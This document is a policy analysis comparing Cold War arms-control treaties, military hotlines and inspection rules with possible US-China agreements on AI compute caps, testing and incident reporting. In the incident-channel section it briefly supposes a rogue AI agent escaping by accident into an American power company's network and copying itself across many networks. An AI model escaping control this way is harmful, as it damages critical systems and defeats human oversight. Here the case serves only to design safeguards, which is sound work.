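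Jackson also wanted different people on the delegation. General Allison left, and Edward Rowny took his place as the Joint Chiefs' representative. Rowny later told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that the other American departments changed their delegates every year or two, while most of the Soviet team had served since SALT I. He was the only member of the original American SALT II team still serving at the end.

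### What the military asked for in return

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped nuclear testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the moratorium as a partial success that then failed. In 1963 the three governments agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

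The Joint Chiefs feared that the United States would relax and be caught out again. They made their support conditional on four safeguards:

- an active programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories able to keep their scientists;
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly;
- better means of detecting Soviet and Chinese tests.

President Kennedy confirmed these commitments in a letter to the Senate's party leaders, and the Senate approved the treaty. The United States conducted well over half of its nuclear tests after 1963, almost all of them underground. The ban ended most radioactive fallout from American and Soviet tests, which was one of its main purposes. But it hardly slowed the development of warheads, partly because of the safeguards.

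Later presidents made similar bargains. In 1972, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird tied his support for SALT I to funding for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. In June 1979, less than two weeks before signing SALT II, President Carter approved full development of the MX, a large new land-based missile.

Rowny told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that the Chiefs endorsed SALT II with little enthusiasm. He had cabled them his objections to several concessions, such as letting only the Soviet side keep heavy missiles and leaving the Backfire bomber out of the count. The Chiefs resisted some of these concessions, he said, but the White House overruled them on most. They eventually described the treaty as a useful but modest step, under what he called great pressure. Rowny said that only the head of the Marine Corps dissented. Rowny himself retired from the army so that he could oppose the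 treaty. He was a committed opponent, but his account shows at least that an official endorsement can conceal a dispute that senators will hear about anyway.

The largest spending commitment came with New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia. Senator Jon Kyl, who led the Republican side in the bargaining, wanted money for the ageing laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The Obama administration first planned to spend about $80 billion on them over ten years, and raised this to more than $85 billion while the treaty was before the Senate. It also committed itself to modernising missiles, submarines and bombers. Kyl still voted against the treaty. Congress later passed a law to cut spending, so the administration asked for less in its 2013 budget than it had planned. A president cannot bind later Congresses to provide promised money, and if it stops,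 senators cannot take back their consent to the treaty.

### The Senate's record

The table shows how many votes each treaty needed, which was two thirds of the senators who voted for or against it. The table omits the Interim Agreement because it went through both houses as ordinary legislation.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban (1963) | 80–19 | 66 | Approved |
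| ABM Treaty (1972) | 88–2 | 60 | Approved |
| SALT II (1979) | None | – | Never approved |
| Intermediate-range missiles, INF (1988) | 93–5 | 66 | Approved |
| Comprehensive test ban (1999) | 48–51 | 66 | Rejected |
| New START (2010) | 71–26 | 65 | Approved |

Military leaders endorsed all six treaties, including the two that failed. Their support may be close to a requirement, but it has not been enough to secure approval. Six cases are too few to support much more than this, particularly because presidents seldom submit a treaty that the Joint Chiefs oppose.

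SALT II was never ratified, because of both Senate opposition and bad timing. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee backed it by only 9 to 6 in November 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and in January President Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. Both countries still said they would respect the treaty's main limits, and they largely did until President Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986.

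The Senate approved the INF Treaty more readily, since few senators could accuse Ronald Reagan, a Republican president, of being soft on Moscow. The treaty also eliminated the whole class of missiles, with inspections, which the 1982 "walk in the woods" proposal would not have done. Even so, Senate leaders delayed the debate in May 1988 until the two governments had settled in writing several disputes about inspections.

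The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would have banned underground tests too, is perhaps the most instructive failure. President Clinton offered six safeguards, including a large scientific programme to maintain warheads without testing them and a right to leave the treaty if that programme failed. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty. But the directors of the weapons laboratories told senators that they could not yet guarantee the programme would work, and six former defence secretaries urged rejection. The Republican leadership scheduled the vote with less than two weeks' notice. When Clinton saw that he would lose, he asked for a delay but did not get one. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, compared with thirteen for New START.

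Legislatures can also approve a treaty that never enters into force. The Senate approved START II, which would have made deeper cuts in nuclear warheads, by 87 to 4 in 1996. The Russian parliament approved it in 2000 on the condition that the Senate also accept related agreements on missile defence. No president submitted those agreements to the Senate. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes that the treaty was never implemented.

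### After New START expired

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The two governments extended the treaty once, in 2021. Inspections had stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and did not resume after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

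New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to its central limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump wanted a new and better treaty. His under-secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said that it should cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address the growth of China's arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador replied that China would not join such negotiations at this stage.

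Six days after New START expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Either president can withdraw such a promise at any time. Without inspections, each country must rely on its own intelligence to estimate the size of the other's arsenal. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that if the United States began to expand its arsenal, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster.

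In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source who said that Moscow and Washington were holding no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in further initiatives. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration, which the White House published as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that they did not set out any steps towards limiting their arsenals.

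Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the two larger nuclear powers must first make deep cuts. This may mean China's position is changing, but an omission from a short statement is weak evidence. Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up, and that this would be hard for him. By December 2026 the three leaders had agreed to talk but had not agreed on a limit that could be put forward for approval.

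### The Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Diplomats led both sides for much of the negotiation and struggled with technical questions that depended on one another, such as how many centrifuges Iran could run and how much enriched uranium it could store. The United States wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, and many combinations of limits could achieve that.

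In February 2015 Iran brought the head of its atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, into the nuclear talks. The United States responded by sending its energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Salehi had earned his doctorate. Scientists at the American national laboratories could check proposals while the talks continued, and Salehi could tell his government which proposals were workable for its facilities. The two men settled much of the technical part, while the foreign ministers dealt with sanctions and the overall bargain.

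They succeeded as much because of their rank as their expertise. Unlike Dobrynin and most of his colleagues, both ran the institutions whose knowledge the negotiators needed. Good engineers without that authority would have been less useful.

The approval of the deal was much weaker. The Obama administration treated it as an unsigned political commitment and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. Congress insisted on a role and passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in May 2015, by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The act required the president to submit the agreement to Congress for a review period, in this case 60 days, during which he could not lift the sanctions Congress had imposed. Congress could stop him from lifting them by passing a resolution of disapproval, but he could veto it.

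The Act shifted the burden of winning a two-thirds majority from the deal's supporters to its opponents. A treaty needs 67 votes in a full Senate, but under the Act 34 senators could protect the deal by refusing to override a veto. No veto was needed, because in September 42 senators blocked a final vote on the resolution of disapproval, which 58 supported. The House then voted 269 to 162 against a separate measure to approve the agreement. The deal took effect without the approval of either house.

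In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter that a future president could revoke a nuclear agreement made without Congress's approval. President Trump did not need a vote in Congress to withdraw from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

A treaty might not have stopped Trump from leaving the Iran deal, since President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. But a deal approved by two thirds of the Senate would have had some Republican supporters with a stake in keeping it. Obama probably could not have obtained that majority, so his realistic choice was between a fragile commitment and no commitment. For clauses (c) and (d), a review law modelled on the Iran Act might let an AI agreement start even if a majority in Congress opposed it. China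 would then have to decide how much to concede in return for a US promise that might last only until the next election.

### Governments owned the weapons

When Nixon accepted a freeze on missile launchers, he was limiting forces that he commanded. Companies built the missiles, but the government ordered and paid for them, and no manufacturer could deploy one itself. A cap on training compute would instead restrict how private firms use chips they own or rent to make products they sell. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent in this respect because it covers private chemical plants.

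Ownership also affects who knows the facts. The Joint Chiefs could tell a president what the military would lose under a missile limit because their services operated the missiles. An American AI delegation would have to rely on the laboratories for such facts and might, somewhat like Dobrynin, learn them piece by piece from friends who asked not to be named.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes a binding agreement, criticizes Beijing for sending foreign ministry officials instead of engineers to earlier AI talks and Washington for choosing its treasury secretary to lead later ones. The Iran talks partly support this criticism. However, Smith, a lawyer, and Kissinger, a political scientist, produced SALT I. Someone with political authority can lead a delegation if technical experts have a real chance to check the text, which Kissinger's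 back channel denied them.

The same article argues that AI has nothing that can be counted the way naval tonnage once was, and that a complying research programme would look the same as a cheating one. This is a serious objection to limits on research or on what models can do, but a weaker one to limits on very large training runs, which need data centres that are hard to hide.

Companies would probably also have to be won over, as the Joint Chiefs were. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects firms with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its purpose. A military leader who wanted a new submarine could get it from the government seeking his support, but a laboratory would give up future revenue that the government may not be able to replace. Even so, a president might offer companies something modeled on the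 safeguards of 1963.

| Safeguard in 1963 | Possible equivalent for a training cap | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Continue tests underground | Let laboratories train freely below the cap | Better methods may make smaller runs as dangerous as the prohibited ones |
| Keep the weapons laboratories strong | Pay for research on safety and testing | Some of that research will also make models more capable |
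| Stay ready to resume atmospheric tests | Keep chips and staff ready for larger runs | The other country may see this as preparation to break the agreement |
| Detect foreign tests better | Fund the monitoring of data centres and chip sales | Companies may fear for their trade secrets |

The third row would need the most care. Atmospheric tests were easy to detect, and preparing for one did not produce a better weapon. But a stock of chips, like the spare missiles that worried Reagan in 1982, would be ready for use as soon as the agreement broke down, and a laboratory might also use it secretly while the agreement was in force. If American companies demanded such a reserve in return for their support, China would have good reason to demand inspections of it under clause (d), and the same companies might resist those inspections.

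## Where do military and intelligence chains of command part from treaty-making authority?

In both the United States and China, the officials who make international agreements do not command the armed forces or control most of their government's secrets. During the SALT arms control talks, Soviet diplomats did not know the names of their own country's weapons. An AI limit signed by a foreign ministry takes effect in a military data centre only when someone with authority over the armed forces orders compliance.

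### The American chains

Treaty-making in the United States runs from the president through the State Department to the Senate, or to Congress as a whole. Military command runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the officers who lead American forces in each region or field. The secretary of state is not in that chain. The intelligence agencies also work for the president, and the agency that classifies a piece of information usually decides who else may see it. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, belongs to the Defense Department, and its director also leads the military's Cyber Command.

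The Pentagon may negotiate with foreign governments itself, under *DoD Instruction 5530.03, International Agreements* (2019). The secretary of defense delegates this authority by subject. For example, a regional commander may make agreements on combined exercises, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency may make agreements on exchanging military intelligence. The NSA director may make agreements on cybersecurity technology, including recognising another country's tests and writing test specifications together. This comes close to clause (b), the exchange of model-testing methods, at least for tests of a model's ability to break into computers. An older Department of Defense memorandum, *Delegation of Authority to Negotiate and Conclude International Agreements*, gave an assistant secretary similar authority for agreements on defending computer networks.

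A Pentagon official can conclude an agreement only with delegated authority and a law that covers the subject. If the agreement will bind the United States in international law, the State Department must also specifically authorise it through a process known as Circular 175. An under-secretary of defense must approve any agreement that could significantly affect relations with another country, which would include almost any AI agreement with China. If carrying out the agreement would take new legislation, as clause (c) probably would, the department's general counsel and its head of legislative affairs must approve it first.

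The instruction also restricts what Pentagon staff may do when dealing with foreign officials. An official who receives an unexpected proposal from a foreign officer may take the paper but may not start negotiating. Negotiators who tentatively accept something beyond their negotiating instructions must tell the other side that it is not final. Nobody may present an idea as a US government proposal if it departs from those instructions. This last rule applies even to Pentagon staff on delegations led by the State Department, who otherwise follow the head of the delegation. These rules would arguably have allowed Paul Nitze's "walk in the woods", provided he made clear that the package was his own.

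### The Chinese chains

Under China's constitution, the State Council, the cabinet led by the premier, conducts foreign relations and concludes treaties. The Central Military Commission, which does not answer to the State Council, commands the armed forces. Xi Jinping heads the commission, the Communist Party and the state, so both chains of command lead to him.

Foreigners can easily misread the position of China's defence minister. He meets his foreign counterparts, but his ministry, which belongs to the State Council, does not command the army. Some ministers have carried more weight because they also held a senior post on the Central Military Commission. One of them, General Cao Gangchuan, who visited the United States in 2003, was a vice-chairman of the commission (Kan 2014, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, Congressional Research Service).

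*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the coming AI talks by the Asia Society, an American think tank, calls the Chinese military a "parallel channel". The Central Military Commission has its own science and technology body, whose rapid-response groups look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. The think tank judges that the foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the PLA, the planning commission or the internet regulator. This judgement rests partly on inference, because outsiders cannot see how Xi's instructions pass between the two chains. Even so, a Chinese foreign minister could bind China in international law by signing clause (d), while the officer guarding a military computing site would still wait for an order from the Central Military Commission.

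| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Makes international agreements | President, through the State Department | State Council, mainly through the foreign ministry |
| Commands the armed forces | President, through the secretary of defense | Central Military Commission |
| Meets foreign militaries | Defense Department | Defence ministry and the PLA's office for international cooperation |
| Can instruct everyone above | President | Xi Jinping |

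Only the US and Chinese presidents can commit both chains of command, and they need to use wording that their subordinates can carry out. In November 2026, according to the US treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found no written statement containing the promise, so neither military had an agreed text to turn into orders.

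### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Governments can avoid much of this problem by letting the commanders make the agreement and carry it out. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft often threatened one another at close range, and ships sometimes bumped. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two navies then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement. William Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributed this speed to practical discussion among naval staffs, away from political attention.

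Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in May 1972, at the same Moscow summit as SALT I. Each navy promised to take steps to avoid collisions, to stay out of the other's formations and to keep its surveillance ships at a safe distance. If a captain breaks these rules, the other navy protests through the naval attaché, the officer who represents the offending navy at its country's embassy. Delegations from both navies also meet once a year to review incidents.

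The naval historian Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the annual meeting was in doubt in 1980. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan the previous December. In April the American ship *Harlan County* went to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and the US Navy counted six Soviet violations in eight days. Navy officials protested to the attaché, and two more incidents followed. The head of the navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, then considered postponing the meeting, which was due in Moscow on 12 May.

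The secretary of defense's office did not agree to delay the review. A legal adviser there argued that postponement might allow the Soviet Union to claim that the United States had broken the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. He added that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow, where their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Americans declined the lavish entertainment offered outside the city.

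In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that the reviews had "worked very well". He said that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them, and that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was praising his own service's agreement, and Winkler does not count incidents before and after 1972. But Lehman described changes on both sides, at a time when his government had little wish to flatter Moscow. The US Navy was still holding the annual consultations with Russia after the pandemic interrupted them in 2020.

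The admirals had unusual advantages. They could order their captains to follow the rules, both crews had seen each incident, and neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident.

### US-China agreements and hotlines

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed their own maritime agreement. Its full title, as FAS lists it, describes a "consultation mechanism" to strengthen military maritime safety. The agreement provided for officers to meet, so it did less than the 1972 rules, which guided captains at sea.

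On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The PLA held the 24 crew members for 11 days while China's leader, Jiang Zemin, demanded an apology. The two defence ministries had no hotline at the time. According to Kan, the PLA agreed to one only in November 2007.

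Under the resulting system, set up in 2008, one capital requests a call and the other has at least 48 hours to respond, though officials may talk sooner. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) describes two failures. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser at the Pentagon. The two militaries did not speak until about 24 hours later. In February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

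Beijing had suspended the hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and agreed in November 2023 to restore it, according to *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, UA.News' summary of *South China Morning Post* reporting. Austin's request evidently still reached someone, since the ministry gave a reason for refusing it.

The hotline equipment worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. But when the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and then did not call back. This is roughly what one would expect from duty officers who are not allowed to speak until political leaders decide what to say. Chinese leaders also suspect that the United States uses hotlines to provoke China and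 then talk its way out of the consequences.

China and the United States have both withheld military contact during disputes. The PLA repeatedly suspended exchanges over American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States cut off contact in 1989 after the killings around Tiananmen Square, and a Pentagon memo outlined another suspension after the 2001 collision. The White House objected, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved contacts case by case instead. Most of the testimony about the hotline comes from American officials, so it is stronger evidence that China stayed silent than of its reasons for doing so.

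### An AI incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had proposed it, according to the Tom's Hardware article *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which drew on Reuters. Either government might use it to warn the other about a rogue AI system or to explain that an autonomous system's action was not an attack.

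Neither Bessent nor He commands forces or runs an intelligence agency. Suppose He's office notified the Treasury that a Chinese company's AI agent had accidentally escaped into an American power company's network. The NSA and Cyber Command might already have found the intrusion and begun preparing a response as if it were an attack. The notice would help only if it reached them quickly and they had orders to take it into account before acting.

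The naval agreement offers a better model for this than the hotline. A notice could count as delivered when the sender transmits it, so it would not depend on a minister's willingness to take a call. The duty officer would acknowledge it within, say, an hour and leave discussion for later. A 48-hour wait is too long when software can copy itself across many networks in that time. Leaders could approve in advance the facts that duty officers may disclose, such as when the incident began, which systems it affected and whether the government had ordered it. The two sides would also hold regular reviews, even when relations were bad, so that a government that had missed a notice would have to explain why.

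A government could use a bare notice to pass off a real attack as an accident, so the receiving side would want evidence, probably computer logs. Those logs might reveal a company's methods or an intelligence agency's access. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protected sensitive information. He added that each would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The navies never had this difficulty, because their own crews reported every near miss.

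Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents that cause grave physical or economic damage. His example was a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system launched by accident. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought that both leaders should quickly hear about any incident affecting nuclear command systems. They are the only people who could then restrain both chains of command.

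The US and Chinese militaries are also working on their own channel. A working group on crisis communication met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, with a director from the Pentagon's policy office on the US side and a PLA senior colonel on the Chinese side. According to UA.News, the Chinese foreign ministry announced in September that the countries would finish a memorandum on the subject, but the Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements after the meeting. If a military AI system caused an incident, each channel's staff might assume that the other would handle it. Copying every notice to both channels would be a simple precaution.

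### The national security exclusion

This division of authority matters even more for inspections, because a treaty can promise access to places that the military controls. The United States has already dealt with this problem in its agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States did not have to accept inspections, but it has offered them since 1967, mainly to show countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

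In 1998 the United States signed an Additional Protocol, which gave the IAEA more information and access to more places. Article 1.b allows the United States not to apply the protocol wherever doing so would give inspectors access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to locations and information associated with them. The United States alone judges what qualifies. Secretary of State Colin Powell's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), which recommended the protocol for Senate approval, explained that the affected department or agency would make each decision alone, subject to the president's authority. The exclusion could even cover some activities at civilian nuclear sites. An agency that did not want to refuse entry altogether could use "managed access", admitting inspectors but limiting what they can see.

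Congress repeated the exclusion in the 2006 law implementing the protocol, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The law bars declaring or inspecting any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. The exclusion also covers contractors. Under a defence procurement rule headed *National security exclusion*, a contractor may notify a Pentagon programme manager that it has to report an activity to the IAEA, and the manager must then carry out a security assessment. The State Department can therefore negotiate access for inspectors that another department later denies at a particular site.

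The Defense and Energy Departments supported the protocol, but they would probably have resisted it without the exclusion. Other countries lost little by accepting the exclusion. As Powell noted, the protocol contained no arms control commitments, so inspectors in the United States were not checking a limit on American weapons. Under clause (d), however, inspectors would be checking the cap in clause (c), and China would be relying on the result.

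### A data centre with civilian and military users

Suppose an American company runs a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and rents 20,000 of them to a defence contractor. Each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what a recent chip might manage in practice. The Pentagon invokes the exclusion for the contractor's part of the building. If the training cap is 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the excluded chips would reach it in 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> / (20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup>) seconds, or about 174 days.

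| Chips that inspectors cannot see | Time needed to reach the cap |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 694 days |
| 20,000 | 174 days |
| 100,000 | 35 days |

If a fifth of one data centre were closed to inspectors, China could not rule out a training run that broke the cap within six months. Several smaller closed areas could together hide such a run if the company linked the sites. China would presumably claim the same right to close areas to inspectors, and the PLA's rapid-response groups already look for commercial technology it could use. A great many Chinese data centres might have a military customer.

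A model with both civilian and military users is harder to deal with than a building. A laboratory might train a model for the public, and the armed forces might then adapt it with classified data. Because the American exclusion extends to information "associated with" protected activities, an agency could argue that the records of the original training run now reveal something about a military system. If that argument succeeded, the laboratory could exempt a run from inspection by finding a military customer afterwards. To prevent this, the agreement could settle whether each run is open to inspection before the run starts, and protect only the later military adaptation.

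Negotiators would also have to decide whether the cap binds the armed forces. If the exclusion covers only inspections, a military run above 3e26 still breaks the agreement, although the other side would need its own intelligence to discover it. If the exclusion also covers clause (c), either government could train a model of any size by calling it military. The American wording excludes the "application" of the protocol wherever applying it would lead to access. If the four-clause agreement copied that wording, lawyers could dispute whether the cap still applied at an excluded site.

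A workable compromise might limit the total number of chips each country can exclude from inspection. Five thousand chips would take almost two years to reach the compute cap, and inspectors could return well before then. For larger military sites, the two sides could use a form of managed access, in which inspectors count the chips and measure the electricity supply without seeing any programs. Electricity readings would show how heavily the chips were being used but not what they were computing. These checks could prove that a site was too small or too idle for a prohibited run, but they could not rule one out at a busy site. The defence ministries might also regard even the number of chips as a secret.

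### Secret tests of frontier models

Some of the American officials best qualified to exchange testing methods under clause (b) work in secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear warheads, and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. They look for signs that a model could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. In mid-2026 the Asia Society described them as the only parts of the US government that had run ongoing classified tests of frontier models.

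President Trump ordered a second classified process, for cyber capabilities, on 2 June 2026. National security agencies lead it in coordination with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models but does not license them. The agencies are to develop a secret benchmark and use it to decide which models need special attention. Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

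Secrecy limits even what these testers can say about their methods. If a weapons scientist told a Chinese counterpart that a model had given a dangerous answer about bomb design, she would be confirming that the answer was correct. American law protects much of this knowledge as Restricted Data, and the 2006 law did not permit sharing it even with the IAEA, whose inspectors the United States had invited. The cyber benchmark is also secret because its thresholds might reveal what American agencies can do in attack and defence. The Department of Defense instruction requires officials to coordinate the release of classified military information with the policy and security offices before making any commitment to a foreign government.

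The Asia Society expects the NSA to insist on a large role in judging models at home but doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the first rounds with China. An American delegation might therefore have to defend a threshold set by people who never meet the Chinese negotiators and cannot explain their reasons to them. CAISI can talk more freely and has voluntary testing arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. But officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the order. As CAISI takes on more classified work, its staff will be able to discuss less of it abroad.

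China may not have a counterpart for the NNSA to talk to. The think tank found no sign that Chinese institutions had built comparable arrangements for testing models under classified conditions. It still suggests that nuclear, biological and chemical risks could be the easiest subject for early talks, because neither government wants other countries or groups to acquire such weapons. However, the American experts on nuclear risks work under some of the strictest secrecy rules.

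There is a partial precedent for getting around those rules. The NNSA and Anthropic developed a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear conversations, and other developers are now getting the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Before talks began, the White House could ask the NNSA to clear a similar package for China. The package might explain how to set up a test, keep it from leaking and grade the answers, without including any questions, correct answers or pass marks. Chinese testers would have to write their own questions, and neither side could check whether the other's test was as strict as its own.

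## What approval would an AI agreement need in the United States?

Once the Pentagon and the other agencies have cleared a text, the president must decide how to commit the country to it. He can submit it to the Senate as a treaty, ask both houses of Congress to approve it, or conclude it on his own constitutional authority. He can also make a political commitment, which is not legally binding. Agreements made by the first three routes have the same status in international law. They differ in which houses of Congress, if any, must approve them and in how easily a later government can undo them.

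| Route | Source of authority | Vote needed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Article II of the Constitution | Two thirds of the senators present | Binding abroad. Broad support at the start makes it costly to abandon. |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A statute | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Binding abroad. A later Congress can repeal the statute. |
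| President's own agreement | The president's powers under Article II | None | Binding abroad, but no legislator has a stake in keeping it. |
| Political commitment | The president's power to conduct diplomacy | None | Any president can drop it without breaching international law. |

### How each route works

The only procedure the Constitution sets out for making international agreements is a treaty approved by two thirds of the senators present. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its internal manual, allows treaties on any subject genuinely of concern in foreign relations, as long as they are consistent with the Constitution. A single treaty could therefore contain all four clauses. But clauses (c) and (d) would also need domestic legislation, which the House of Representatives would have to pass as well as the Senate.

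Presidents now make most binding international agreements as executive agreements rather than treaties. According to an extract from the American Law Institute's draft restatement of US foreign relations law, published on its ALI Adviser website, the federal government made 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in its first 50 years under the Constitution. Between 1939 and 1989 it made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, almost 17 for every treaty. These totals give a postal arrangement the same weight as a missile limit, so they are poor evidence of how presidents handle commitments as large as a compute cap.

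Most executive agreements rest at least partly on a statute. Congress can authorise an agreement in advance, as it did in 1792 when it let the postmaster general make arrangements with foreign postmasters. It can approve a finished text, as it did with the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. It can also let an agreement proceed unless it votes to disapprove within a set time, which is roughly how it dealt with the Iran deal.

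The executive branch sometimes claims that an existing statute gives it enough authority to make an agreement, even if the statute does not mention international agreements. The Congressional Research Service reports that, for an agreement to pay Canada for flood protection in the Columbia River basin, the State Department relied on an earlier treaty and a law that only provided the money. An administration might likewise cite CAISI's budget as authority to exchange testing methods under clause (b). The same argument would be very weak for clause (c), because funding to test models does not imply a power to forbid private companies from training them.

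An earlier treaty can also authorise later executive agreements. In 1957 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Japan about criminal jurisdiction over American troops, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements and had known that this one was planned. If the two governments wanted to adjust the technical terms of an AI treaty without a new Senate vote each time, they would be wise to include that power in the treaty and explain to the Senate how they planned to use it.

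On the third route, the president relies on his own powers under Article II. The State Department lists his authority to represent the nation abroad, to recognise foreign governments, to command the armed forces and to see that the laws are carried out. He may not make an agreement that conflicts with an act of Congress. Since 2023 the department has cited Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine, agreements on the status of American forces in Ecuador and Paraguay, and the multilateral agreement that set up the Board of Peace.

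Courts have said little about how far this power extends. The Supreme Court has upheld agreements settling claims against foreign governments, partly because the president may decide which governments to recognise. That reasoning does not clearly apply to AI. A president takes less legal risk in promising what his own officials will do, such as sending a notice under clause (a), than in promising what a laboratory in California will do.

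The president needs the least authority for a political commitment. In every statement on such commitments that it had published up to July 2026, the State Department cited only the president's Article II power to represent the nation and choose the form of its diplomacy. One of these commitments, the Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, is a direct precedent for an AI agreement. The executive branch evidently believes it can make promises to other governments, even about military AI, without a vote in Congress. Presidents also use political commitments for major matters, such as the Islamabad memorandum with Iran of June 2026.

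### Circular 175

Under the 2006 version of the State Department's manual, officials need written approval from the secretary of state or an authorised deputy before they negotiate a significant agreement or even hold exploratory discussions about one. The approval process is called the Circular 175 procedure, after a circular the department issued in 1955.

To get approval, officials write an action memorandum and attach an analysis by the department's lawyers and a draft of the agreement, if they have one. The legal and legislative affairs offices and any other agency with a substantial interest must clear the memorandum. For the four clauses, those agencies would surely include the Defense and Commerce departments. The memorandum must also describe plans for consulting Congress and identify any spending beyond the approved budget. If an agreement would probably require a major new regulation,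 as clause (c) would, officials must consult the White House budget office in good time.

Officials need permission to sign an agreement as well as permission to negotiate it, although one memorandum can request both. Before anyone signs a text in two languages, a language officer normally certifies that both versions have the same meaning. That would be a sensible time to check the Chinese words for "training run" and "data centre".

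By law, every agency must consult the secretary of state before concluding an international agreement, although one consultation can cover a whole class of agreements. A Commerce Department order applies Circular 175 to the department's own agreements, which matters for clause (b) because CAISI is part of that department. If CAISI wanted to make similar agreements with several countries, the State Department could give it a blanket authorisation instead of considering each one from the beginning.

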